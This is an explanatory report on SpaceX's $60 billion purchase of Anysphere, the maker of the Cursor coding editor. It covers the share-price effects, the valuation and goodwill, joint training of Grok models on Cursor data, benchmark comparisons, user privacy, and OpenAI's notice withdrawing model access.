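Before the market opened on June 16, SpaceX's shares were up more than 10%. After the company announced the Cursor deal, the gain was 5.64%, according to Parameter. The drop is weak evidence that investors disliked the deal. A fall from about $212 to $203 a share takes over $110 billion off SpaceX's value, nearly twice the price of Anysphere, so the deal alone would not justify it even if Anysphere were worthless. Prices also move more before the market opens because few people are trading.

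The shares finished the day at $201.80, about 5% higher than on Monday, according to Tech Jack Solutions. They had already been rising before investors heard of the deal, so the gain doesn't show that investors liked it. The investor Bill Ackman saw an advantage in the high share price because it reduced dilution, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

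The deal was also far too small to explain the fall that followed. Between the $211 peak and the close on August 5, SpaceX lost about $1.36 trillion in market value, more than 22 times what it paid for Anysphere. Condon, Fortune and Barchart discussed the decline in early August without blaming Cursor. The purchase might have added to the general worry about SpaceX's AI spending, but the price record does not isolate that effect.

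Existing SpaceX shareholders saw each of their shares lose about 36% of its value between signing and closing. Because of that fall, SpaceX had to issue more shares for the deal, which reduced those shareholders' combined stake by roughly 1% of the company.

### What different shareholders gained or lost

By December the result depended mostly on when people had acquired their shares.

| How the owner got the shares | Price per share | Value on December 4 of each $1 million |
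|---|---|---|
| In exchange for xAI shares, February | about $105 | about $1.25 million |
| In the public offering, June 11 | $135 | $978,000 |
| At the close on June 12 | $160.95 | $820,000 |
| At the close on June 16 | $201.80 | $654,000 |
| In exchange for Anysphere shares, August 14 | about $129 | $1.02 million |

The xAI figure is less reliable than the others, because Musk's two companies agreed on that price before SpaceX had a market value. People who bought on the stock market in the first few days did worst, though Musk lost the most on paper. The shares' first-day rise had made him the world's first trillionaire, but Condon reported that Forbes put his wealth at $783 billion by early August. He had agreed not to sell any of his shares for 366 days, with no early release.

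Anysphere's former owners had a small gain, though many of them probably couldn't sell yet. An investor who received $1 million worth of SpaceX shares at closing, or about 7,750 shares at $129, would have held about $1.02 million worth on December 4. Under the usual six-month rule for unregistered shares, that investor can first sell on February 16, 2027, unless SpaceX registers the shares sooner. The six months end on Sunday, February 14, and the next day is a market holiday.

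If the price on that date were $108, as on August 5, the holding would be worth about $837,000, and at $146, as in October, about $1.13 million. The investor breaks even at $129. Other holders may also sell around then, because up to 352 million shares will be released from the longer lock-ups when SpaceX reports its next quarterly results.

An employee could have done better if, for example, they had unvested stock units worth $1 million at closing and all of them vested on October 28. If SpaceX had registered the shares by then and no other restriction applied, the employee could have sold them that day at $145.23 each, for about $1.13 million before tax.

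## Was $60 billion a reasonable price?

The $60 billion price was in line with what investors were paying for fast-growing AI companies in early 2026. It was about 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue from business customers in June, and about 13 times its total annualised revenue in the weeks after the purchase closed. But Anysphere had not reported any profits. Whether SpaceX paid too much depends mostly on how much of Cursor's revenue it can keep after paying to run the AI models.

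### How buyers judge such a price

A company is worth the profits its owners can expect from it, with distant or uncertain profits counting for less. The buyer of an established company can start from last year's profit, but analysts couldn't do that with Anysphere, so they used multiples of its revenue. Revenue multiples are easy to compare between companies but don't account for costs.

For SpaceX to earn a return of 10% a year on its $60 billion, Cursor would have to be worth about $97 billion in five years. If a mature Cursor would be worth 25 times its annual profit, it would need to earn about $3.9 billion a year by then. At a 20% profit margin, that would require about $19 billion in annual revenue, or growth of 33% a year from the September 2026 annual rate of $4.6 billion. At a 10% margin, it would require about $39 billion, or growth of 53% a year. The return, time frame, valuation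 multiple and margins are invented, and the calculation leaves out any further money SpaceX puts into Cursor.

### Which revenue figure?

Cursor's revenue rose so quickly in 2026 that the multiple depends heavily on the date of the figure.

| Period in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Customers included | $60 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2 billion | All | 30 |
| April | $2.7 billion | All | 22 |
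| May | $3 billion | All | 20 |
| June | $2.6 billion | Businesses only | 23 |
| June | $4 billion | All | 15 |
| August 14 to September 30 | about $4.6 billion | All | 13 |

Nordqvist calculated the multiple of 23 from the lower June figure, which comes from company data that Reuters reported. That figure is below the $3 billion that Bloomberg reported in May because it leaves out individuals who pay for their own subscriptions. The two June figures are consistent, since a total of $4 billion, which ABI Research also reported, would mean that businesses supplied 65% of Cursor's revenue, slightly more than the estimated 60% in March. The multiple of 23 therefore overstates the price relative to revenue, because SpaceX also bought the revenue from individuals.

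In April, Granda used the March revenue figure and calculated that the price was 30 times revenue, which he called "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool that was winning large companies as customers. The March figure was already out of date, and the $2.7 billion reported during April's funding talks gives a multiple of 22.

The price also included Anysphere's cash. Analysts often subtract a company's cash from its price and add its debt to get its enterprise value. Subtracting the $2.7 billion in cash that Anysphere had at the end of January leaves about $57.3 billion, before adding any debt. This lowers the multiple only slightly, from 23 to 22.

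### What investors paid for similar companies

SpaceX agreed to pay slightly more than twice the $29.3 billion valuation from Anysphere's November 2025 funding round. Annualised revenue had grown by a larger factor, from just over $1 billion to $2.7 billion, so the price was a lower multiple of revenue than investors paid in that round.

SpaceX's price was also 20% above the $50 billion valuation discussed in the April funding talks, or about 15% above if the planned $2 billion of new money is added to that valuation. Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20% to 40% more than the market price to get control, so this premium was fairly small. But the April round never closed, and its valuation was already high.

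The next table compares the price with other valuations from the same period. Some multiples are based on annualised revenue and others on a full year's revenue. Using a full year's revenue makes a growing company's multiple higher.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin | September 2025 | $10.2 billion | about $155 million, annualised | about 66 |
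| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | $13.1 billion in 2025 | 38 |
| xAI | February 2026 | $250 billion | roughly $3 billion in 2025 | about 80 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion, annualised | 27 |
| Anysphere | April 2026 | $60 billion | $2.7 billion, annualised | 22 |

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it was also growing very fast and selling a coding agent to large companies. Investors paid a somewhat higher multiple for Anthropic, which is reasonable because it owned its models, while Anysphere had to pay other companies for most of the models its customers used. The xAI figure is the least useful because Musk ran both companies.

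SpaceX could have paid the going rate for Anysphere and still have overpaid if investors were too optimistic about AI companies in general, which the comparison can't rule out. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Granda estimated that xAI lost 44 cents per dollar of revenue even before interest, tax and depreciation.

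### Anysphere's accounts

SpaceX's prospectus lists $3.1 billion in assets and $550 million in liabilities for Anysphere at the end of January 2026, which leaves net assets of $2.55 billion. Neither these figures nor the filing SpaceX made at closing includes a profit or loss for Anysphere, but the change in its cash allows a rough estimate. Anysphere had around $1 billion in cash in the summer of 2025 and raised another $2.3 billion that November. It had $2.7 billion by the end of January, so assuming no other large changes, it had used about $600 million in roughly half a year.

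Anysphere spent part of that on buying Graphite, and advance payments from customers can make a company's cash look better than its results. The estimate is too rough to use as a loss figure. But it is consistent with the negative gross margin The Information reported for the same winter, and it suggests that Anysphere was spending faster than it had the previous summer.

### Goodwill

SpaceX paid more than 20 times Anysphere's net assets of $2.55 billion, and its accountants had to explain the difference. Accountants first look for valuable things that the acquired company's balance sheet left out, such as Anysphere's software, brand and customer contracts. The rest of the price is goodwill, which covers a team that already works well together, future customers, any benefits of combining the companies, and any overpayment.

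Suppose the software, brand and customer contracts are valued at $10 billion. With the $2.55 billion in net assets, that accounts for $12.55 billion of the $60 billion price. The remaining $47.45 billion would be goodwill.

According to Nordqvist, SpaceX expected most of the price to become goodwill but had not yet published a final breakdown of the price when the deal closed. The total in that breakdown will probably be less than $60 billion, because US accounting rules treat much of the value of employees' unvested awards as future pay. Those rules also value the shares at their market price on the closing day, while the merger agreement used a seven-day average.

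How the price is divided between goodwill and assets such as software and customer contracts affects SpaceX's later profits. A company spreads the cost of software or customer contracts over the years it expects to use them, which reduces its reported profit in each of those years. Goodwill stays on the balance sheet at full value unless a yearly test shows that the business it belongs to is worth less than its recorded value. The company must then write down the goodwill and report a loss, although it pays out no cash.

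A write-down would be a public sign that SpaceX had overpaid, but shareholders may never see one even if Cursor does badly, because companies test goodwill for a whole business unit. If SpaceX counts Cursor as part of a larger AI unit, strong income from renting out data centres could keep that unit's value high enough to avoid a write-down.

### The first revenue after closing

Cursor brought in $608 million from the closing on August 14 to the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克出手整合AI编程业务* (2026), which attributes the figure to SpaceX's financial filing. That is about $12.7 million a day over 48 days, or $4.6 billion a year at the same rate.

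The $608 million figure is plausible. It is 16% more than the revenue Cursor would have made in 48 days at the $4 billion annual rate reported in June, which is about $526 million. Unlike the earlier figures, it is revenue over a known period, though quarterly accounts are unaudited.

It also suggests that growth had slowed. Cursor's annualised revenue reportedly doubled in the three months to June, then rose by only about 16% in the next three. The two periods may not be strictly comparable. ABI Research describes the $4 billion as annual recurring revenue, which companies often calculate from signed contracts, sometimes well before they can count the money as revenue. Late August is also a slow time for business. Even so, the gap is wide enough that growth probably slowed.

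Cursor contributed only $608 million of the AI division's $7.56 billion in third-quarter revenue, or 8%, and about 12% of the increase from the previous quarter. Analysts had expected $6.47 billion, as Gerut reported, so the division would have beaten their forecast without Cursor. If the division had included Cursor for the full quarter, its revenue would have been about $560 million higher at the same daily rate.

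The $608 million is revenue before costs. If Cursor's gross margin was still only a few per cent, it kept perhaps $30 million of that after paying for models and computing. At a 50% margin, it would have kept $304 million. The margin may have improved after closing, because SpaceX could now run more of Cursor's work on its own chips, but revenue alone doesn't show whether it did.

### Reasons to think SpaceX paid too much

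The usual revenue multiples for software companies make Cursor's price look more reasonable than it is, mainly because Cursor's margins have been thin. A typical software company with Cursor's revenue and a gross margin of 75% would have a gross profit of about $3.5 billion a year, and $60 billion would be 17 times that. With a gross margin of 10%, which is probably higher than Anysphere's actual margin in April, gross profit would be $460 million and the price would be 130 times that.

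Cursor also depended on competitors for many of the models its users wanted. Those companies could raise their prices, sell their own coding tools for less or stop supplying Cursor. SpaceX couldn't withdraw if the deal harmed those relationships, so it accepted this risk at the full price.

Programmers can switch tools easily, too. They keep their code in ordinary files that any editor can open, and many pay by the month. 凤凰网 reports that the terminal version of SpaceX's Grok Build can import settings from Claude Code and continue work that a user began in Claude Code or Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI could build the same features for people leaving Grok Build.

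Large companies take longer to change tools because they have to approve suppliers and train staff. But the market had already shifted from editors that help a programmer write code to agents that do the whole job. Sacra found that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed Cursor's in late 2025, less than a year after Claude Code launched, and that Codex's had reached $1 billion by January 2026. A buyer who pays for many years of future profit needs the product to keep its market position throughout those years.

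### Reasons to think the price was fair

Cursor's revenue growth made the price look more reasonable within months. Sacra put annualised revenue at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025, so it had nearly quadrupled by September. Some investors expected it to pass $7 billion by the end of 2026, according to 鲍 in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. At that level, $60 billion would be less than nine times revenue. But revenue would have had to grow by about half in the last four months of the year, much faster than it seems to have grown over the summer.

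Cursor could also be worth more to SpaceX than to other buyers. At Cursor's September revenue rate, raising its gross margin by 10 percentage points through the use of SpaceX's own models and chips would be worth $460 million a year. SpaceX also got programmers' data for improving Grok and access to about 50,000 corporate customers. Those benefits are hard to price because they might appear as better models or higher sales elsewhere in SpaceX, which Cursor's own accounts wouldn't fully show.

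Morningstar tried to include them. The deal lowered its average estimate of SpaceX's value by $1 a share, or about $13 billion in total. But in its most optimistic scenario, better AI revenue raised the estimate from $154 to $169 a share, or by about $200 billion. On those estimates, SpaceX slightly overpaid for a small chance of a very large gain.

Paying in shares also helped SpaceX. At $129 a share, the stock market valued SpaceX at about $1.7 trillion when the deal closed. That was 54 times its annualised second-quarter revenue, compared with the roughly 13 times revenue it paid for Anysphere. SpaceX's owners gave up about 3.4% of the combined company, including shares for employees' unvested awards and options, for a business that supplied about 7.6% of its revenue at third-quarter rates. The exchange was less favourable than those percentages suggest, because SpaceX was making an operating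 profit by then and Cursor may not have been.

Morningstar estimated that SpaceX shares were worth $62 each, which would make the roughly 465 million shares SpaceX committed worth about $29 billion. If that estimate was right, SpaceX bought Anysphere for about half the official price, and the sellers took the risk that the share price would eventually fall to $62.

But SpaceX could have used its highly priced shares for other things. If it could have sold the same shares to investors for $60 billion in cash, then buying Anysphere meant giving up whatever else that money would have bought. In practice, it would have struggled to raise the full amount. It had sold 639 million shares in its record-breaking listing, and selling another 465 million two months later would probably have pushed the price down. It also could not have paid from savings alone, because it had $51.3 billion in cash and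 cash equivalents at the end of September and was spending nearly $20 billion a quarter on new assets. Anysphere's owners were willing to take all 465 million shares at the market price, which few other sellers would have done for a deal of this size.

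## Has joint training produced better models?

SpaceX expected the purchase to improve Grok, and Grok improved quickly after the two companies began working together in April 2026. In May it ranked 17th on an index that compares AI models, and by mid-August it had matched OpenAI's flagship, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). Anthropic's best models stayed ahead. It is hard to tell how much Anysphere contributed, because SpaceX also gave Grok a new base model and a great many chips during those months.

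### What Anysphere could do alone

Anysphere released Composer 2, a new version of its coding model, in March 2026, a month before it signed with SpaceX. It started from Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and trained it further. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, meaning Moonshot publishes the numbers the model learned in training so that other companies can download and build on it.

According to *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5*, Anysphere at first presented Composer 2 as if it had built the whole model itself, leaving out that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, later said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. The omission was embarrassing, but starting from Kimi made sense because the company was short of chips.

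The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages in Anysphere's own training. In the first, continued pretraining, the model kept learning to predict text, but from a mix with much more code. The second was reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the first stage made the second more productive, because models that predicted code better also became better agents.

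Anysphere ran the second stage in close copies of real Cursor sessions. In the online shop's free-shipping task, a model might know how to write the new rule but call Cursor's search tool in a format the harness can't read, or change the checkout file and forget the basket page. Practicing with the real tools gives the model a chance to learn from those mistakes. Each practice task also needs a codebase that runs and the software it depends on. Anysphere used earlier Composer models to set these up and check them, according to Cursor's *Composer*.

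A model trained so closely around one harness may perform worse in another. VentureBeat noted that Composer 2 appeared to be available only inside Cursor, so outsiders had little chance to test this.

Composer 2.5 followed on May 18, built on the same Kimi model. Anysphere's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. If Robinson's figure for Composer 2 also refers to compute, Anysphere's share for that model was 75%. Since the compute used to train Kimi was the same in both totals, Anysphere would have nearly doubled its own training compute.

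The resulting model, Composer 2.5, rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Like Composer 2, it cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 had cost ten times as much in March. But Composer was specialized for coding and depended on another company's base model. By the time Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor was training a much larger model with SpaceX's AI division.

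### Grok 4.5, the first joint model

Musk announced in an X post, preserved by Backlist, that a base model with 1.5 trillion weights had finished training. He wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into a supplementary stage and that more was to come. Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI division released on July 8, is almost certainly the finished version, since it belongs to the division's model family of that size.

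Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* puts the company's contribution at "trillions of tokens" of data on how people and agents work with code. That amount is fairly plausible, because Grok 4.5 itself used about 1.9 million tokens per task in one set of coding tests, according to NeuronFeed. At that rate, about half a million tasks would produce a trillion tokens, though much of that would be the same code sent to the model again at each step.

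The Cursor team also described how it and SpaceX's AI division made practice problems that the best existing models failed. Engineers specified a problem and how to check a solution, and then large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment for it. The team said some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

SpaceX supplied the chips. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes SpaceX's AI division as saying it used "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Anysphere could hardly have paid for training at that scale on its own.

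Grok 4.5 scored much higher than Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 56 compared to 38. Both scores follow from the gains listed in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). NeuronFeed reported that Grok 4.5 matched GPT-5.5 on a separate index of coding agents but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5. Grok 4.5 used about a quarter as many tokens as Fable 5.

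Axios reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". It was cheap, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. But within a day of the launch, Musk conceded that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026).

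The joint training also made one of the tests unreliable. The companies had accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an older copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark of programming tasks. The Cursor team disclosed the mistake but couldn't tell how much it had helped the model. It left CursorBench out of its published results and said it had removed the data for future models.

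### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Grok 4.6 came out on August 12, five weeks after Grok 4.5. The next table compares it with the best models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released by then. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis and the other scores from SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026). Outside organisations ran all of these tests, but SpaceX chose which results to put in the card, and the card's coding comparisons leave out Google's Gemini models.

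| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 56 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| FrontierCode (would a project accept the change?) | 56.6% | 61.3% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 54.0% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Marathon (jobs that can take hours) | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
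| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (hard command-line tasks) | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| GDPval (office work, rating) | 1,526 | 1,753 | 1,849 | 1,741 | 1,728 |

Grok 4.6 was close to the leaders on FrontierCode, which checks style and scope as well as whether the code works. The test was run by Cognition, a Cursor competitor with no reason to favor Grok. On the longest jobs, Grok 4.6 was far behind and had hardly improved on Grok 4.5. That matters because the product's makers were promoting long-running agents. There is therefore a real gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult programming work, despite their equal index scores.

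Grok 4.6 did better at office work and at using tools. It tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). In another set of long office projects, it took about 53 steps on average and Opus 5 took about 103, but Opus 5 produced better work.

Grok 4.6's price stayed at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. An agent job with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $2.30 with Grok 4.6, $6.25 with Opus 5 and $6.50 with Sol, before any discount for input the model has already processed. List prices don't show what a model costs to run, and SpaceX may have accepted a thin margin to win customers.

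In August, Musk predicted that the next model, Grok 4.7, would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The model took nearly six weeks to arrive. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that on September 14, a week before the release, Musk rated it about equal to Claude Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1.

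Grok 4.7 was still a clear improvement. The companies trained it jointly on a new, larger base model, with a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. It scored about 38% on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.1, scored 57.9%. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%, ahead of Sol's 41.7% and behind Fable 5.1's 51.8%.

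Fable 5.1 was also much more expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). OpenAI by then charged $4 and $20 for Sol, while SpaceX kept Grok 4.7 at $2 and $6. OpenAI also had a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The Cursor team reported a GDPval rating of 1,695 for Grok 4.7 and 1,542 for Astra, but that result alone doesn't show how the two compared at programming.

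### Whose data went into the training?

In the model card for Grok 4.6, SpaceX disclosed "supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agent work. SpaceXAI's public summary of training content lists "data from users and contractors" among the text used for Grok 4.5 but names Cursor only in connection with Grok 4.6, although the Cursor team had already announced that trillions of tokens of Cursor data went into Grok 4.5.

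In the online shop example, a record of the session could include the programmer's request, the files the agent opened, the failed test and any corrections. Anonymising it would remove the programmer's name and perhaps the shop's, but web addresses, product names or an unusual pricing rule can still identify a business. In its account of the training, SpaceX didn't explain how it removed such details.

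A Cursor setting called Privacy Mode determined which users' work the companies could use. If a user turned it on, outside model suppliers were not to keep the user's data, and Anysphere promised not to train on the user's code, though it might store some to run certain features. Otherwise, Anysphere could train on prompts, pieces of code and editing actions. Employers could require Privacy Mode for their staff, so the training data probably came more from individuals and small teams than from the large companies SpaceX most wanted as customers.

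Programmers who discussed the deal online disagreed about how far to trust these promises. One asked what data SpaceX could be getting, since Cursor's commercial terms ruled out keeping any for training. Another thought every AI supplier's policies left enough room to get around such promises. Neither offered evidence that Anysphere had used data from people who had opted out.

Osmani, a software engineer, considered Grok 4.5 "markedly better" but was more worried about safety and openness. He wanted SpaceX to publish its safeguards and advised anyone considering Grok to think about where their data and users were. For a company with sensitive code, a clear answer to that question may matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

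### Grok 4.8 and Musk's comparison

Musk said in mid-September that Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion weights, would finish training that week. On November 10, he said it had only just entered reinforcement learning. Part of the delay came from building new systems in C and C++ to replace the software for reinforcement learning and running the model, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Musk also said that the model's scores were rising but that he wasn't impressed with its current state.

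On the same day, Musk wrote on X that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, by about February 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Musk's admission is more convincing than his forecast. He had a strong incentive to praise his own model, and he could see test results that outsiders could not. Grok 4.8 was unfinished, though, so the gap could have narrowed before its release. His forecasts have been too optimistic about both dates and quality, as with Grok 4.7. Grok could also overtake Opus 5.5 and still trail a newer Anthropic model.

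By the end of November, Grok 4.8 was reportedly in beta testing but had no public price or benchmark results, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). The period Musk had given for final adjustments then passed without a release. According to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), a faint "9" in a teaser image led to rumours of a launch on December 9, which SpaceX had not confirmed.

### Was it Cursor's data or more compute?

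SpaceX could test whether joint training produces better models by training the same model twice with equal compute, once with Cursor's data and once with ordinary code in its place, and comparing the results. Neither company has published such a test, so outsiders can only compare models that differ in several ways.

The jump of 18 index points from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is the largest and the hardest to explain. Grok 4.5 had a new base model and was trained with Cursor's data, new practice problems and tens of thousands of recent chips. Any of these could have produced much of the gain.

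Grok 4.6 allows a narrower comparison because SpaceX built it from Grok 4.5. At the same effort setting, its score on CursorBench, which tests programming tasks in Cursor, rose only from 66.7% to 69.9%. Office work improved much more. If GDPval's ratings work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Grok 4.6's work to Grok 4.5's about 79% of the time. Programming in Cursor should have shown the clearest improvement if Cursor's data had been the main cause.

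The CursorBench comparison may understate the gain, because the leaked codebase could have raised Grok 4.5's score. Skills learned from programming can also help with spreadsheets and reports. Still, when the Cursor team explained Grok 4.6's training at launch, it listed a longer run, better training methods, data generated by other models and "high-quality engineering data", but did not single out data from Cursor's users.

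Composer is better evidence for the value of Anysphere's people and methods. Anysphere turned an open model into a competitive coding agent before SpaceX's chips could have made much difference. Even there, the effects of data and compute are hard to separate, because Anysphere seems to have nearly doubled its own training between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Grok most likely improved because SpaceX had plenty of chips and Anysphere knew how to train coding agents with them. The users' data probably helped too, but by an unknown amount.

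SpaceX released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before it owned Anysphere, so those gains came from the partnership the companies had agreed to in April, although some people in the industry credited the acquisition for Grok's recovery, 第一财经 reported. Grok 4.7, the first joint model released after the purchase closed, came out only five weeks later, so much of the work on it had probably begun before the closing.

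## Can a SpaceX product still offer its rivals' models?

In early December 2026, Grok Build still offered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as Grok. Two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and it reversed that decision only on December 2.

Many programmers had picked Cursor because it let them choose among several companies' models. A programmer at the online shop could try Claude on the free-shipping rule and switch to GPT if Claude kept leaving out the basket page, without leaving the editor. In *xAI Cursor*, the commentator patrickauld argued that this choice was Cursor's real value because coding harnesses were becoming alike.

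Every request and answer passes through Cursor's harness, so competing model makers had to consider what SpaceX might learn from that data. Their main worry was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. If 10,000 programmers used Cursor to ask GPT for bug fixes one day, SpaceX could save the requests and the fixes the programmers had paid for, then train Grok to produce similar ones. OpenAI's terms forbid this, but OpenAI can't easily see what happens to an answer after sending it.

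Before SpaceX used its option, patrickauld predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would not let Musk's company look through records of how people used their models and would cut Cursor off.

### Windsurf in 2025

Anthropic had restricted another coding tool's access to its models a year earlier. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, which made an AI code editor much like Cursor, for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf still had some capacity through other companies that ran Claude, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts.

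Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay.

OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. In July, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access to Claude. The product had barely changed, so Anthropic had evidently objected to OpenAI as the expected owner.

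### What the merger agreement said about suppliers

SpaceX and Anysphere knew that the same thing could happen to Cursor. The merger agreement in SpaceX's June filing let SpaceX withdraw if Anysphere's business seriously deteriorated, but it did not count damage the deal itself did to relations with "partners (including business or model partners)", or any revenue lost as a result. If OpenAI had dropped Cursor in July because of the merger, and Cursor had lost a tenth of its revenue as a result, SpaceX could not have withdrawn over that loss alone.

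A promise about suppliers offered one possible way around the exclusion. Anysphere gave SpaceX a list of its ten largest suppliers and promised that none had given notice of cancelling a contract since the end of 2025. The promise had to be true again at closing, so a cancellation notice from a listed supplier would have broken it. Even then, SpaceX could have refused to close only if the breach amounted to a serious deterioration in the whole business. Lawyers could have argued over whether the exclusion still applied, because it doesn't cover promises meant to deal with the merger's consequences.

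SpaceX never had to test this argument, because OpenAI waited until after the closing.

### OpenAI's notice

On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed November 12 as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says this was the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, probably 90 days, since November 12 was exactly 90 days after the acquisition closed.

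Until then, Cursor's users would keep the OpenAI models they already had, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including Astra, its next flagship.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and gave examples from Twitter and xAI, two Musk companies that SpaceX owned by then. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar.

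OpenAI did not accuse Anysphere of anything. It praised the Cursor team, with which it had worked for nearly four years.

The second example is more convincing because it concerns the kind of misuse that owning Cursor would make easier. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision would strengthen OpenAI's Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon. Forkast treated the withdrawal mainly as another round in the feud between Musk and OpenAI, which he had co-founded and later sued. He had lost that lawsuit in May.

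OpenAI treated Cursor more gently than Anthropic had treated Windsurf. OpenAI acted after the purchase was complete and gave 76 days' notice. Anthropic had acted on reports of a purchase and given fewer than five days' notice.

### How much did Cursor depend on OpenAI?

Musk responded on X, "I couldn't care less", and called OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, untrustworthy. Truell was more regretful. He wrote that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's first users and had trusted it to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

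Many people on X didn't believe the 5% figure. Even if it is accurate, it could understate the problem. If Truell counted the short completions that programmers accept with Tab, which ran on Anysphere's own model, those would outnumber agent jobs many times over and make every outside supplier's share look small. Traffic share also doesn't show how many customers rely on a model. A programmer who uses GPT only for the hardest job in every 20 sends it just 5% of their traffic, but might leave if Cursor stopped offering it.

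The sales at stake for OpenAI were small if Truell was right. Cursor's revenue after the purchase was running at about $4.6 billion a year. If Cursor spent nearly all of that on models, and 5% of the spending went to OpenAI, OpenAI would have received about $230 million a year, or around 1% of its own revenue at the rate of early 2026. Even without sales to Cursor, OpenAI would have kept some of that money from users who moved to Codex or continued to pay for GPT directly.

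Those who wanted to stay could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts with an API key, a code that lets a program use another company's service at the key owner's expense. They would then pay OpenAI's standard prices on top of their Cursor subscription. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that several features depended on Cursor's own connection to the models and would not work with a personal key. *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) pointed out that a key wouldn't bring GPT to Tab completion, though Tab hadn't used GPT before the notice either.

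Customers had little legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that European rules on switching cloud services help customers leave a provider but don't help when a provider withdraws. European users also had fewer alternatives for a time because SpaceX had launched Grok 4.5 in July without making it available in the EU, as Axios reported.

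### The agreement of December 2

On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without announcing a new end date. The extension was still open-ended when SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on November 30. Two days later, the companies announced a new agreement.

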